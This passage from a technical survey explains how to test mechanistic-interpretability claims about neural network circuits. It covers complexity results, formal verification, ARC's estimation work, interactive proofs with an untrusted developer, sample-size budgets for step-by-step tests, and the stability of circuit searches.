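| Can patching some k or fewer neurons carry over another input's answer? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k or fewer neurons overlap with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
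| Does the answer survive the deletion of any k neurons from a set H? | coNP-complete, but feasible if H is small | coNP-hard, but feasible if H and the number of input neurons are small |
| Which sufficient circuit contains at least one neuron it can't do without? | Efficient | Open |

Running a proposed circuit and the full network once each shows whether the circuit is sufficient for one input. But no efficient algorithm can find a small sufficient circuit for every network unless P = NP. If the circuit must be sufficient for every input, even checking it is hard, which puts the search problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ, widely believed to be harder than NP. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that solvers for logical satisfiability, which often work well on NP-complete problems, might help with the single-input problem. Under standard assumptions, the every-input problem can't be efficiently translated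 into satisfiability.

The problem stays hard even when the network is shallow or the circuit is small. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can limit the exponential part of its running time to the network's depth and the circuit's size. Efficient algorithms also can't guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size. The question about deleting neurons from H is more manageable, because one can try every subset. With 20 neurons in H, that takes about a million runs for one input.

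The last row of the table describes a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which is easy to find. One way is to delete the neurons one at a time, in any order. The full network gives the right answer, so if the empty one doesn't, some deletion must change the answer from right to wrong. The circuit just before that deletion is sufficient, and it needs the deleted neuron. Binary search finds such a deletion in about 17 runs for a network with 100,000 neurons. The circuit may still include thousands of useless neurons.

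Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automatic circuit discovery. A well-known method tests components one at a time and deletes each one whose removal has a small enough effect on behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These can contain superfluous parts and can fail on inputs the search didn't use.

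The hardness results apply to the worst case, and trained networks might be easier to analyze. Adolfi and colleagues accept this but argue that the experiments so far count against it. The results also concern exact answers. Random runs can still test whether a proposed circuit, however it was found, agrees with the network on most inputs.

### The cost of each claim

The costs below leave out constant and logarithmic factors. Where ε is missing, it is fixed.

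| Claim | Access | Can a small test settle it? | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network equals a known function on all but a share ε of inputs | Random runs | Yes | 1/ε runs | Fischer, for the minimum |
| The network equals a known function on all N inputs | Chosen runs | No | N runs | Yao's principle, from Goldreich |
| A string of n bits belongs to a linear code without short relations | Chosen bits | No | n bits | Goldreich |
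| Some direction among n activations predicts the answer | Natural prompts | No, testing costs as much as learning | n/ε prompts | Chen and colleagues, August 2026 |
| The same | Chosen activations; may abstain if they aren't Gaussian | Partly | n^(2/3) queries | Chen and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Switching on one of n components never destroys the behaviour | Chosen on/off patterns | Yes if patterns are uniform, no if their distribution is unknown | √n or exponential in n | Chen and colleagues, *Testable Testing* |
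| Some k components nearly suffice | On/off patterns fixed in advance | Only for small k | About 2^√k patterns | Nadimpalli and Patel |
| The network outputs 0 on the inputs that occur, with an unknown distribution | Single weights and input bits | No | Nearly n reads | Czumaj and Sohler |
| Some Boolean circuit with s gates computes the function | Chosen runs | Few queries, but no efficient test if pseudorandom functions exist | s⁶/ε² queries, time exponential in s | Diakonikolas and colleagues; Servedio |
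| Some u neurons reproduce the answer on one input | All weights | Easy to check a given set, hard to find one | NP-complete | Adolfi and colleagues |

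## Using proofs and explanations when sampling falls short

To be 95% confident that a claim fails on less than one case in a billion, a tester would need three billion random runs without an error, and even those couldn't show that a network *never* does something. For stronger guarantees, the tester can use the network's weights to prove a claim about every input in some region, or to estimate how often a rare failure occurs. The network's developer knows it better and can also help, even if the tester doesn't trust them.

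### Proving that a circuit matches the model

A *formal verifier* takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that every input in the region satisfies the condition. One method calculates bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and a network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Each term is at most 1, so the method bounds the sum by 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never positive together. The verifier can find this tighter bound by splitting the region at zero and bounding each half separately. With k neurons that might be on or off, there can be 2^k cases, so large networks are hard to verify.

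Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied a verifier to circuits in image classifiers. They joined the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and asked the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. They certified two kinds of robustness:

- *Input robustness*: on every image within a small distance of the given ones, the circuit's outputs stay within a tolerance of the full network's. The components outside the circuit have fixed activations, such as zero.
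- *Patching robustness*: on the given images, the outputs stay within the tolerance when the outside components take any activations that inputs from a chosen region can produce.

Patching robustness is a nothing-else claim, and the proof covers infinitely many replacement activations.

The circuit search started from the whole network and deleted components one at a time, keeping each deletion if the smaller circuit still passed a test. One version tested the circuit on sampled inputs, and the other used the verifier.

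| Images | Sampling: circuits with input robustness | Sampling: components kept | Verifier: components kept | Verifier: seconds per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 |

All the circuits found with the verifier are robust, because the search only makes deletions that the verifier can certify. Sampling took about 0.3 seconds or less. A single image in the region with too large a difference between circuit and network is enough to fail a circuit, and a random sample can easily miss it. The percentages for sampling can therefore be low even if those circuits usually agree with the network. For patching robustness, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or average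 activations passed, and certification took up to 90 minutes per circuit.

The proofs show that a circuit reproduces the network's outputs in a region without relying on the other components, but not what algorithm the circuit carries out. The networks were small, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

Their third guarantee concerns size. They distinguish four degrees of minimality, using a toy network that outputs the XOR of six components. The components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. Equal values cancel, so the output is always x₂.

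- All six components form a *quasi-minimal* circuit. At least one of them is essential, although the sixth does nothing.
- The first five are *locally minimal*. Deleting any one breaks the circuit, but deleting the second and third together doesn't.
- The second and fourth are *subset-minimal*. No smaller part of this circuit works.
- The first alone is *cardinally minimal*. No working circuit is smaller.

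A search that deletes one component at a time would remove the sixth and then stop, leaving five times as many components as necessary. It can't get stuck like this if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues proved that this condition holds when the verifier certifies both kinds of robustness together, the patching region contains the input region, and activations from different inputs can be mixed freely. The search then always ends at a subset-minimal circuit.

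Under the same condition, the researchers could also prove lower bounds on circuit size. A *blocking set* is a set of components whose removal breaks the network even if everything else stays. Every working circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set, so if the blocking sets include {a, b}, {b, c} and {d}, a working circuit needs at least two components. The researchers listed blocking sets of up to three components and used a solver to find the smallest selection that includes a member of each. In some runs, the circuit from the one-at-a-time search was that size, which proves that no smaller circuit would pass. Finding the smallest circuit is intractable in the worst case, but these networks were small enough for the solver to help.

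### Circuits built to be verified

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified a circuit in a language model the size of GPT-2 Small. The task is to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and the circuit has only three connections. Somani verified four properties on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts:

- The circuit always makes the same choice as a short reference program.
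- Changing irrelevant parts of the prompt never changes the choice.
- Each connection is necessary, because deleting it changes the choice on some prompts (Somani recorded 640 for each connection).
- Small changes to the final activations never change the choice.

The first three involve a finite number of cases, so checking every prompt in exact arithmetic verifies them. The last one covers infinitely many changes, but its proof is short. The circuit's margin is a weighted sum of the final activations, where each weight is the difference between the two tokens' output weights for that activation. If no activation changes by more than ε, the margin changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of these weights. The choice is therefore safe if the margin is larger than that. Every prompt passed with ε at 0.01, and the smallest safe limit on ε for any prompt was 0.01515. The verification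 took 67 seconds.

The verified model is a modified GPT-2. Somani trained it with attention and activation functions that are easier to verify, removed the steps that rescale activations, and replaced an attention head with a program that selects positions by fixed rules. Installing such a program doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. In an earlier experiment with a model of about 8,000 parameters, further training restored the right answers through connections that bypassed the program. For the larger model, Somani trained only weights whose effect disappears when the program is removed, so training couldn't create a new bypass, although the original network might already have contained one.

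Circuits extracted from the trained heads did less well. For a similar task with brackets, the extracted circuit was exactly right only if it kept all 144 heads. Smaller circuits were often nearly exact but failed on prompts outside the data used to find them. The quotation-mark proof verifies a mechanism, but Somani partly installed that mechanism. The proof also covers only the 1,280 prompts, and a solver found a counterexample outside them.

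### Bounds for replacement networks

Many interpretations of large language models describe a *replacement network*, which researchers train to imitate part of the model. Its neurons, called features, are easier to label because only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder reproduces a layer's activations, and a transcoder reproduces an MLP's output.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to bound how much such a network can differ from the part of the model it imitates. They recorded a layer's activations for variants of a sentence, such as synonym swaps, and defined a region containing these activations and all points between them. The verifier proved an upper limit on the largest error in any coordinate across this region, and a search for bad cases provided a lower limit. For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, they certified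 an error below 1, which is similar to how much the model's own activations changed between variants. Both limits rose in later layers, so a loose upper limit can't explain the larger errors there.

Including the certified bound in the training objective reduced the bound by about 90% for one GPT-2 autoencoder, which also had 81% fewer active features. But a small error doesn't guarantee a stable interpretation. Only two or three of the 20 most active features on the original sentence were proven to stay in the top 20 for every variant.

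Attacks on replacement networks for five model families confirmed that the features are unstable. Replacing one word with a synonym left an average of roughly 11 to 18 of the top 20 features in place, depending on the model, and rephrasing the whole sentence left about 5 to 14. The replacement networks don't cause all of this instability, since GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token after 21% of the single-word replacements. Stability is also useful only when the error is small, because a replacement network whose active features never changed would be perfectly stable but useless to an auditor.

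These proofs check one layer at a time whether a replacement matches the original. They don't show that a feature's label is correct. Current verifiers can't carry a set of sentences through the whole model, so the bounds don't cover a new variant whose activations fall outside the region.

### Short proofs and loose bounds

Earlier work tried to use an explanation to shorten a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that output the largest number in a list. For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, running a model on all 17 million possible lists would prove its exact accuracy. A shorter proof might show from the weights that the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whichever number it attends to.

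"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" evaluates 102 strategies for proving lower bounds on accuracy, using 151 trained models. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism but generally gave looser bounds. The bounds were tighter when the explanation of the mechanism was more faithful. They were loose mainly because the weights contained small irregularities that the explanation didn't cover, and a proof has to assume the worst about these at every step. For example, 10,000 terms that are each +0.01 or −0.01 at random would typically add up to about 1 in magnitude, but a proof that doesn't examine them individually has to allow for a total of 100.

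The theorems are only about the model's accuracy. But they give indirect evidence about its mechanism, because it would be hard to write a short proof with a tight bound from a wrong explanation.

### Estimating without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, wants to use explanations to produce accurate estimates instead of proofs. Someone making an estimate can assume that small irregularities mostly cancel unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

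The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that occurs only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities roughly, whereas observing a catastrophe would take around 10^18. But the estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is a trillion times higher.

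ARC's formal goal is the *matching sampling principle*. It concerns a network with weights θ whose output M(c, x) depends on a context c and a random input x. For each network architecture there should be one estimator, and for each θ an explanation no longer than a constant times the length of θ. Given the weights, the explanation, a context and a tolerance ε, the estimator has to predict the average output over x. It may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error must satisfy

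average over c of (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M(c, x)

A tester would expect this accuracy from averaging 1/ε² random runs. The context prevents the explanation from simply including the answer, because the explanation is too short to list the answers for every context.

The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, which ARC defines only informally. It must deduce its estimate from the network's structure and may not assume that the inputs it has tried are typical. Suppose a rough analysis predicts an average output of 0, but the estimator tries 100 inputs and the output is 1 on each. If there are 2^n possible inputs, the estimator should revise its estimate of the average to 100/2^n, because nothing in the analysis connects those 100 inputs with the rest.

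The strongest published results are for MLPs with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes its averages, correlations and some higher-order departures from a bell curve, without running the network. For a fixed number of layers and n neurons per layer, they proved that their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of n when the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

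The method did especially well on rare events. Using as much arithmetic as 5,695 random runs, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. Sampling is nearly useless for events that rare because the runs would almost never produce one. But the guarantee is for the average error over random networks, so it can't certify that a particular network is safe.

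The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has similar methods for several other random problems, described in its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. Trained networks are much harder. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular higher-order departures important, which the algorithm leaves out unless it is given information about where they are.

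The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how early this work is. It describes tiny trained networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has 10 parameters and handles lists of two. In each of six regions of the input space, the difference between its two output scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. The network would make no errors if a₀ and a₁ were equal in the two regions that contain the line x₀ = x₁. They differ by about one part in 2,048, which leaves a thin wedge of inputs where the answer is wrong. The size of the wedge gives an error rate of 1/(2π × 2,048), or about one in 13,000, close to the measured rate. Estimating the error rate this accurately by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

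ARC estimated the accuracy of a 32-parameter network roughly as efficiently as sampling does. In a 432-parameter network, the researchers worked out what several neurons do, including one that stores the largest of the numbers that came before the most recent one. They could not turn this into an estimate that competes with sampling, and wrote that doing so would be a major breakthrough.

This kind of estimate describes behaviour, but its accuracy depends on an explanation of the mechanism. ARC doesn't require that humans can read the explanation, or even that the estimator can check it. It plans to build the explanation alongside the network during training, with a guarantee that the estimate is accurate on average over the randomness of training. That could work for a developer, but an outside tester who receives a finished network and an explanation has no such guarantee. A false statement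 in the explanation that three conditions are independent would make the estimate badly wrong.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) programme assumes that a good explanation always exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has similarly proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this principle into a precise conjecture about *reversible circuits*, which are circuits of logic gates that never give two different inputs the same output.

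A reversible circuit on strings of 3n bits may have the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so about 1,000 should do so. The chance that none does is about e^(−1,024), or less than 10^−444, so the property would be a remarkable coincidence. Some circuits have it for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the ten zeros into ten ones.

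The conjecture says that an efficient checker exists which takes a circuit and a proposed explanation and meets two requirements:

1. Every circuit with the property has a reasonably short explanation that the checker accepts. (Its length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit.)
2. For 99% of random circuits, the checker accepts no explanation.

Sampling can't replace the checker when n is large, because a random input ending in n zeros has only a 2^−n chance of showing that a typical circuit lacks the property. The checker is weaker than a proof checker, since it may accept a few circuits that lack the property. According to ARC, a checker that never did so would exist if and only if NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

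The conjecture appears to be open. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson (2025) proposed replacing random circuits with certain wide random neural networks, which would bring the conjecture closer to the networks ARC cares about. Even a proof of it wouldn't provide a way to find explanations. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director says good explanations very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable for neural networks at "less than 50-50".

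### Help from an untrusted expert

A developer may have far more data and computing power than an outside tester, but may also have a reason to lie. Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff studied this situation in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020). A *prover* proposes a rule from a known class, and a *verifier* with a limited number of random samples decides whether to accept it. The verifier should usually accept a rule close to the best in the class when the prover is honest, and rarely accept one much worse than the best when the prover lies.

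The verifier can measure the proposed rule's error without help. The hard part is making sure that no other rule in the class is much better. For example, if a developer says that even the best rule of a certain kind mispredicts a model's refusals 20% of the time, the verifier has to rule out every better rule to confirm the claim.

A class of threshold rules shows how a prover can help. Suppose each prompt belongs to one of d topics and has a risk score between 0 and 1. A rule sets a threshold for each topic and predicts a refusal when the score is above it. Finding nearly the best thresholds from random prompts takes a number of samples proportional to d/ε². With a prover, the verifier can proceed as follows:

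1. The prover divides each topic's scores into ranges that each contain at most a share ε/d of all prompts. This takes roughly d/ε ranges. For each range, the prover reports how often prompts fall there and how often the model refuses them.
2. The verifier draws new prompts and tests whether they fit the prover's table. Checking a table with k entries to within ε takes about √k/ε² samples.
3. If the table passes, the verifier uses it to calculate the best thresholds.

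With 10,000 topics and ε at 10%, learning takes about a million samples and verification about 32,000, ignoring constant factors. Most ranges never appear in the verifier's sample, but the verifier can still catch a false table, partly by checking how many prompts share a range with another prompt. Goldwasser and colleagues gave the first protocol for threshold rules with a sample size proportional to √d, up to logarithmic factors. In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2023) proved that the sample size must grow at least in proportion to √d/ε² for classes with VC dimension d.

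Other classes leave a prover with almost nothing to contribute. Consider rules that apply a polynomial with 1,000 coefficients to an input from a finite field with 2^30 elements and output the last bit. If the coefficients are random, the outputs on any 1,000 different inputs are independent coin tosses. Now compare two situations:

1. The model's answers are new coin tosses on every run. An honest prover says that no rule does much better than chance, and the verifier should accept.
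2. The answers follow a secret polynomial. A dishonest prover behaves exactly as the honest one would and says that no rule works. The verifier should reject.

With up to 1,000 samples, the verifier almost certainly sees no repeated input, so it can't distinguish the two situations. Learning the polynomial takes about 30,000 samples, because each coefficient contains 30 bits and each sample reveals at most one bit. The prover can therefore reduce the number of samples by at most a factor of 30. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a result of this kind, where verification needs as many samples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor.

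The argument relies on the same input giving different answers on different runs. In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), Tom Gur and colleagues showed that if the input determines the answer and computation is unlimited, a constant number of samples is enough for any class. The prover describes the whole function, and the verifier checks the description against the samples and then finds the best rule without further help. For a neural network, the description could be its weights, so a tester who already has them is limited by computation rather than samples.

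Gur and colleagues also gave an efficient protocol for k-juntas. When all inputs are equally likely, the verifier needs about 2^k random examples to find nearly the best k-junta, however many variables there are. If the variables are switches that ablate components, the verifier could use the protocol to check a developer's claim that no ten components come close to explaining a behaviour. This would take about 1,000 random ablation patterns, not counting factors that depend on ε. This use adapts the protocol to circuits and is not a published result about networks.

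These protocols can test claims about a mechanism's components when the samples contain the results of random interventions. From prompts and answers alone, the verifier learns only about behaviour. The verifier must run the interventions independently or have another way to ensure the results are genuine, because a developer who controls the samples can make any claim pass.

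## Combining the tests and reporting the result

A claim about a mechanism usually has several parts, and after checking each one, a tester still has to work out what the results imply for the whole claim. The tester also has to consider where the claim came from, because a long search has many chances to turn up a circuit that looks good by luck.

### From the steps to the whole

Suppose a proposed algorithm has k steps, and a fixed alignment map reads the algorithm's variables from the network's activations before and after each one. Step i is wrong on an input if it fails component equivalence there, meaning that the algorithm's rule, applied to the variables found in the network before the step, doesn't give the variables found after it. Let εᵢ be the share of inputs on which step i is wrong. Then

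share of inputs with different answers ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k

The proof follows one input through the steps:

1. Take an input on which no step is wrong. The algorithm and the network start from the same variables.
2. If they agree before step i, the algorithm applies its rule to exactly the values found in the network. The step isn't wrong, so they agree after it too. Repeating this for every step shows that they give the same answer.
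3. A different answer therefore requires at least one wrong step, and the share of inputs with at least one wrong step is at most the sum of the shares.

The sum is exact if no input has two wrong steps and no later step hides an error. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the analysis of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues tested the components separately but did not measure how their errors accumulate.

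The proof works only if the tester measures each εᵢ on the activations that step i receives in the network's own runs. Suppose that in the comparison circuit, the heads in P signal "the first tens digit is larger" with an activation of 0.6. The tester's map labels any activation above 0.5 "larger", so P passes its test. The tester then tests the last step by replacing P's activation with a clean value of 2, and that step passes too. But the last step treats 0.6 as "smaller", so the network gives the wrong answer on the 44% of pairs where the first tens digit is larger. The sum rule does not apply here because the second test used activations that P never produces.

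### What testing each step costs

Take an algorithm with five steps, and suppose the whole may be wrong on at most 5% of inputs, with δ at 5%. The tester can allow each step 1%. One ordinary run tests all five steps, because the tester can record the activations after each of them. If each step also gets a fifth of δ, the number of runs without a failure has to be at least

ln(5/0.05) / 0.01 ≈ 461

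Comparing only the final answers takes ln(1/0.05)/0.05, or 60 runs.

A tester who cares only about the total error rate needs 60 runs rather than 461, because 60 runs in which no step fails already show that at most 5% of runs contain a wrong step. Using all 461 also limits each step's error rate to 1%. A step that is wrong on 3% of inputs has a 16% chance of passing 60 runs, but less than one chance in a million of passing 461. Dividing δ by five also lets the tester certify the steps that pass when another one fails. A tester who will accept only if all five pass can skip the division and stop at 300 runs, since a single bad step would have to pass all of them.

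Equal allowances require the fewest runs, because all the steps share the same runs and the strictest allowance determines how many are needed. Giving one doubtful step 3% and the other four 0.5% each would take about 920 runs.

Checking the intermediate steps also catches errors that cancel out before the final answer. If P outputs its comparison the wrong way round and the last step reverses it again, every final answer is right, but a check of the steps fails on the first pair whose tens digits differ.

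### The cost of having searched

Most circuit claims come from a search. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 candidate circuits on the same 60 inputs, and every candidate disagrees with the model on 5% of inputs overall. Each has a 4.6% chance of matching the model on all 60, so about 46 of them will, and a search for a perfect score will return one of these. The search would have found a perfect score whether or not any candidate was good, so the data used to find a circuit do not count as evidence for it.

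The simplest remedy is to settle on one circuit and then test it on fresh data. With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, that takes 300 runs, however long the search was. As with a claim that allows K different functions, testing K candidates on the same fresh inputs raises the number of inputs to

ln(K/δ) / ε

The formula gives 991 inputs for a thousand candidates and only about 10,300 for every possible subset of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, because each doubling of the number of candidates, K, adds just 69 inputs. Nobody could run all 2^144 circuits on those inputs, but the larger sample is still useful because it covers every set of heads that a search could return. A circuit that matches the model on all 10,300 inputs therefore passes the test even if the search used those same inputs. The ablation method must be fixed, since a search that also varies it has more candidates. This approach doesn't work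 for a learned rotation of the activations, which has infinitely many candidates, so the researcher needs fresh data in that case.

Inputs no longer provide a fresh test once a researcher has looked at the failures on them and used those failures to repair the circuit. Someone else can reduce this problem by holding the inputs and revealing only "pass" or "fail". A researcher who gets only "fail" each time learns nothing that could help tailor the next circuit to those inputs, so ten attempts count as ten candidates and need about 530 inputs.

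Asiaee lists less demanding corrections. A tester can stop sampling candidates that are clearly worse than the others, or limit the expected share of false claims among those accepted instead of the chance of accepting any. Comparing two candidates on the same cases also helps, because the difference between their scores often varies less than either score does. In the handwritten-digit network, merging units with learned maps gave a disagreement rate 3.3 percentage points lower than dropping random units. The Hoeffding interval around that difference extended 6.7 points on either side and so included zero, but the betting interval extended only 1.6 points, which was narrow enough to establish a difference.

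### Whether another search would find the same circuit

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated circuit searches on slightly different data. They used GPT-2 Small and two versions of a Llama model with a billion parameters, on the indirect-object, greater-than and subject–verb agreement tasks. Their search methods estimate each connection's effect from gradients, which is much faster than swapping activations. The overlap between two circuits is again the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

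| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Inputs on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Examples redrawn, with repeats, from one dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The order is odd, because using a new dataset should change the circuit at least as much as resampling an old one. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual connections. The last row also leaves out subject–verb agreement, for which they made no paraphrases.

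Some of the variation comes from the model and some from the search. In GPT-2 Small, the exactly measured effect of a typical connection varied between inputs by about half its average. With gradient estimates, the variation was often larger than the average.

Changing the settings of the search mattered even more. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections with an overlap of 0.086, so the circuits must share 3 of the 35 connections they contain in total. Yet they were about equally faithful, disagreeing with the model on 20% and 19% of inputs, which is good evidence that different circuits can do equally well. On the indirect-object task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or one connection in 14, but those circuits disagreed with the model on about 70% of inputs or more, so that result mainly shows that the search failed.

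An unstable search undermines the claim that a circuit is *the* circuit for the task, but it doesn't refute a circuit that passes on fresh data. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn datasets. Large circuits can pass this threshold by chance. Two random circuits that each keep a share f of the connections overlap by about f/(2 − f), which is 0.03 when f is 5% but 0.82 when f is 90%. The overlap therefore needs to be compared with a random baseline, as Sheng and Fu also found.

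### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against this instability. Their method works with any search:

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently, with probability p.
2. Run the search on the remaining examples and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Keep a component if, with 99.9% confidence, the search selects it in more than a share τ of such runs. Rule it out if the search omits it that often. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

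The guarantee covers up to r additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset. With probability p^r, the random deletions remove every changed example, and the search then sees the same data as before. The changes can therefore move a component's selection rate by at most 1 − p^r. A rate that starts above τ stays above one half as long as p^r is at least 1.5 − τ, which gives

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

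The image classifier experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which protects against one change. For GPT-2 Small, p went up to 0.99, which protects against as many as 59 changes.

The theorem states that every certified decision stays the same, but its proof shows only that the majority vote does. With p at 0.6, a component selected in 96% of runs could drop to 56% after one change. It would still have a majority but fall below τ, so the method would exclude it from the circuit.

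The large guarantees for GPT-2 Small also call for caution. Each task had 100 prompts, so deleting 99% of them leaves one prompt per run on average and none in about 37% of runs. A component must be selected in more than a threshold share of runs, which ranges from 85% to 95% depending on τ, so the outcome depends heavily on how the search handles an empty dataset.

On new prompts of the same kind, the certified circuits matched the ordinary search's perfect accuracy with 38% to 75% fewer connections. With caching, 1,000 searches took about 2.4 times as much computation as one. The gains on images are harder to interpret. On ImageNet photographs, certified circuits classified 95% of images correctly, against 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model. The certified circuits must therefore disagree with the model on at least 17% of images. Anani and colleagues also tested each class's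 circuit only on images of that class, so a "crocodile" circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100%. They used the same images to find the circuits and to test them.

The guarantee applies to the search, so a component that a biased search always selects will be certified, whatever it does in the network. A certified circuit therefore still has to pass a faithfulness test on fresh data.

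### One test from wording to verdict

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues call for shared, revisable guidelines and a public record of replications and negative results. A hypothetical test of the comparison circuit shows what an audit of this kind would have to cover.

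The tester begins by replacing "these heads compare the numbers" with something that can fail. The prompts ask whether a is larger than b, with both numbers drawn uniformly from 10 to 99. The claim has four parts:

1. On ordinary runs, the comparisons of the tens and units digits, as read from P and Q by a fixed linear map, are right and lead to the model's answer by the stated rule.
2. Swapping P's activations with those from another prompt has the effect of changing the comparison of the tens digits.
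3. Swapping Q's activations has the effect of changing the comparison of the units digits.
4. Replacing the activations of all the other heads with those from another prompt changes nothing. The MLPs stay in place.

If the wording is too loose, two people can get different scores from the same runs.

The tester must next decide when two answers count as the same. Lan and colleagues imagine an audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks. Its prompts, baselines and replication are all sound, but the study fails because it scored each component by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors recompute the results using the difference between the logits of "urgent" and "not urgent", several components that had seemed important have no effect or a negative one. This can happen when a model also gives probability to other words. If an intervention raises "urgent" from 10% to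 20% and "not urgent" from 20% to 40%, the probability of "urgent" doubles but the model still favors "not urgent". One sign of a bad score is that a reasonable alternative reverses the result. For the comparison circuit, the tester takes the model's answer to be whichever of "yes" and "no" has the higher logit.

The tester then allows each part up to 1% mismatches, because a trained model makes some mistakes. The test should reject a part with 2% or more. With δ at 5%, this takes about 1,700 runs per part, fixed in advance, and a part passes with 24 mismatches or fewer. In part 3, both numbers in the base prompt have the same tens digit, because otherwise the units digits rarely matter. The tester also runs the control, which exchanges the labels of P and Q. If this deliberately wrong account passes, the prompts were poorly chosen.

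The researcher found P and Q with a search on 2,000 prompts. The tester draws new prompts after the researcher has fixed the heads and the map. Some new prompts will repeat pairs from the search, but this doesn't bias the test because the claim covers all 8,100 pairs equally and the draws don't depend on the search. If information about the test prompts had leaked into the search, the score would usually drop on prompts drawn later.

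Swaps can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the claim. In about 41% of random swaps of P, comparing the tens digits gives the same result in both prompts, so the answer should stay the same. If it often changes in those runs, the swaps are causing this kind of disruption.

| Part | Mismatches, first attempt | Mismatches, second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Steps on ordinary runs | 6 | 5 |
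| 2. Swaps of P | 9 | 8 |
| 3. Swaps of Q | 208 | 12 |
| 4. Other heads replaced | 22 | 15 |

The first attempt fails on part 3. In nearly all of the 208 failures, the swap did not change the answer, which suggests that some other head also supplies the units digits. Part 4 should have detected that head, but it passed because the tester drew its prompts from all pairs, and the units digits matter in only one pair in nine. The researcher finds the head and adds it to Q. The tester then repeats all four parts on new draws, this time using pairs with equal tens digits in part 4 as well, and every part passes.

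Requiring all four parts to pass doesn't increase the risk of accepting a false claim. If one part has a mismatch rate of 2% or more, the claim is accepted only if that part passes by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. The risk of rejecting a good claim does add up across the parts. It is about 15% if all four mismatch rates are exactly 1%, but negligible if they are all below 0.5%. The second attempt gave a false claim another chance to pass, so the total risk of accepting one is up to 10%. A tester who expected to need two attempts could have allowed 2.5% for each to keep the total risk at 5%.

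The revised claim passed on the second attempt, under a procedure that has at most a 10% chance of accepting a claim with 2% or more mismatches in any part. The most common mistake in reporting this result is to shorten it to "the model compares numbers with these heads". The error shows up when someone words the question differently and the circuit no longer matches the model.

### What a report has to state

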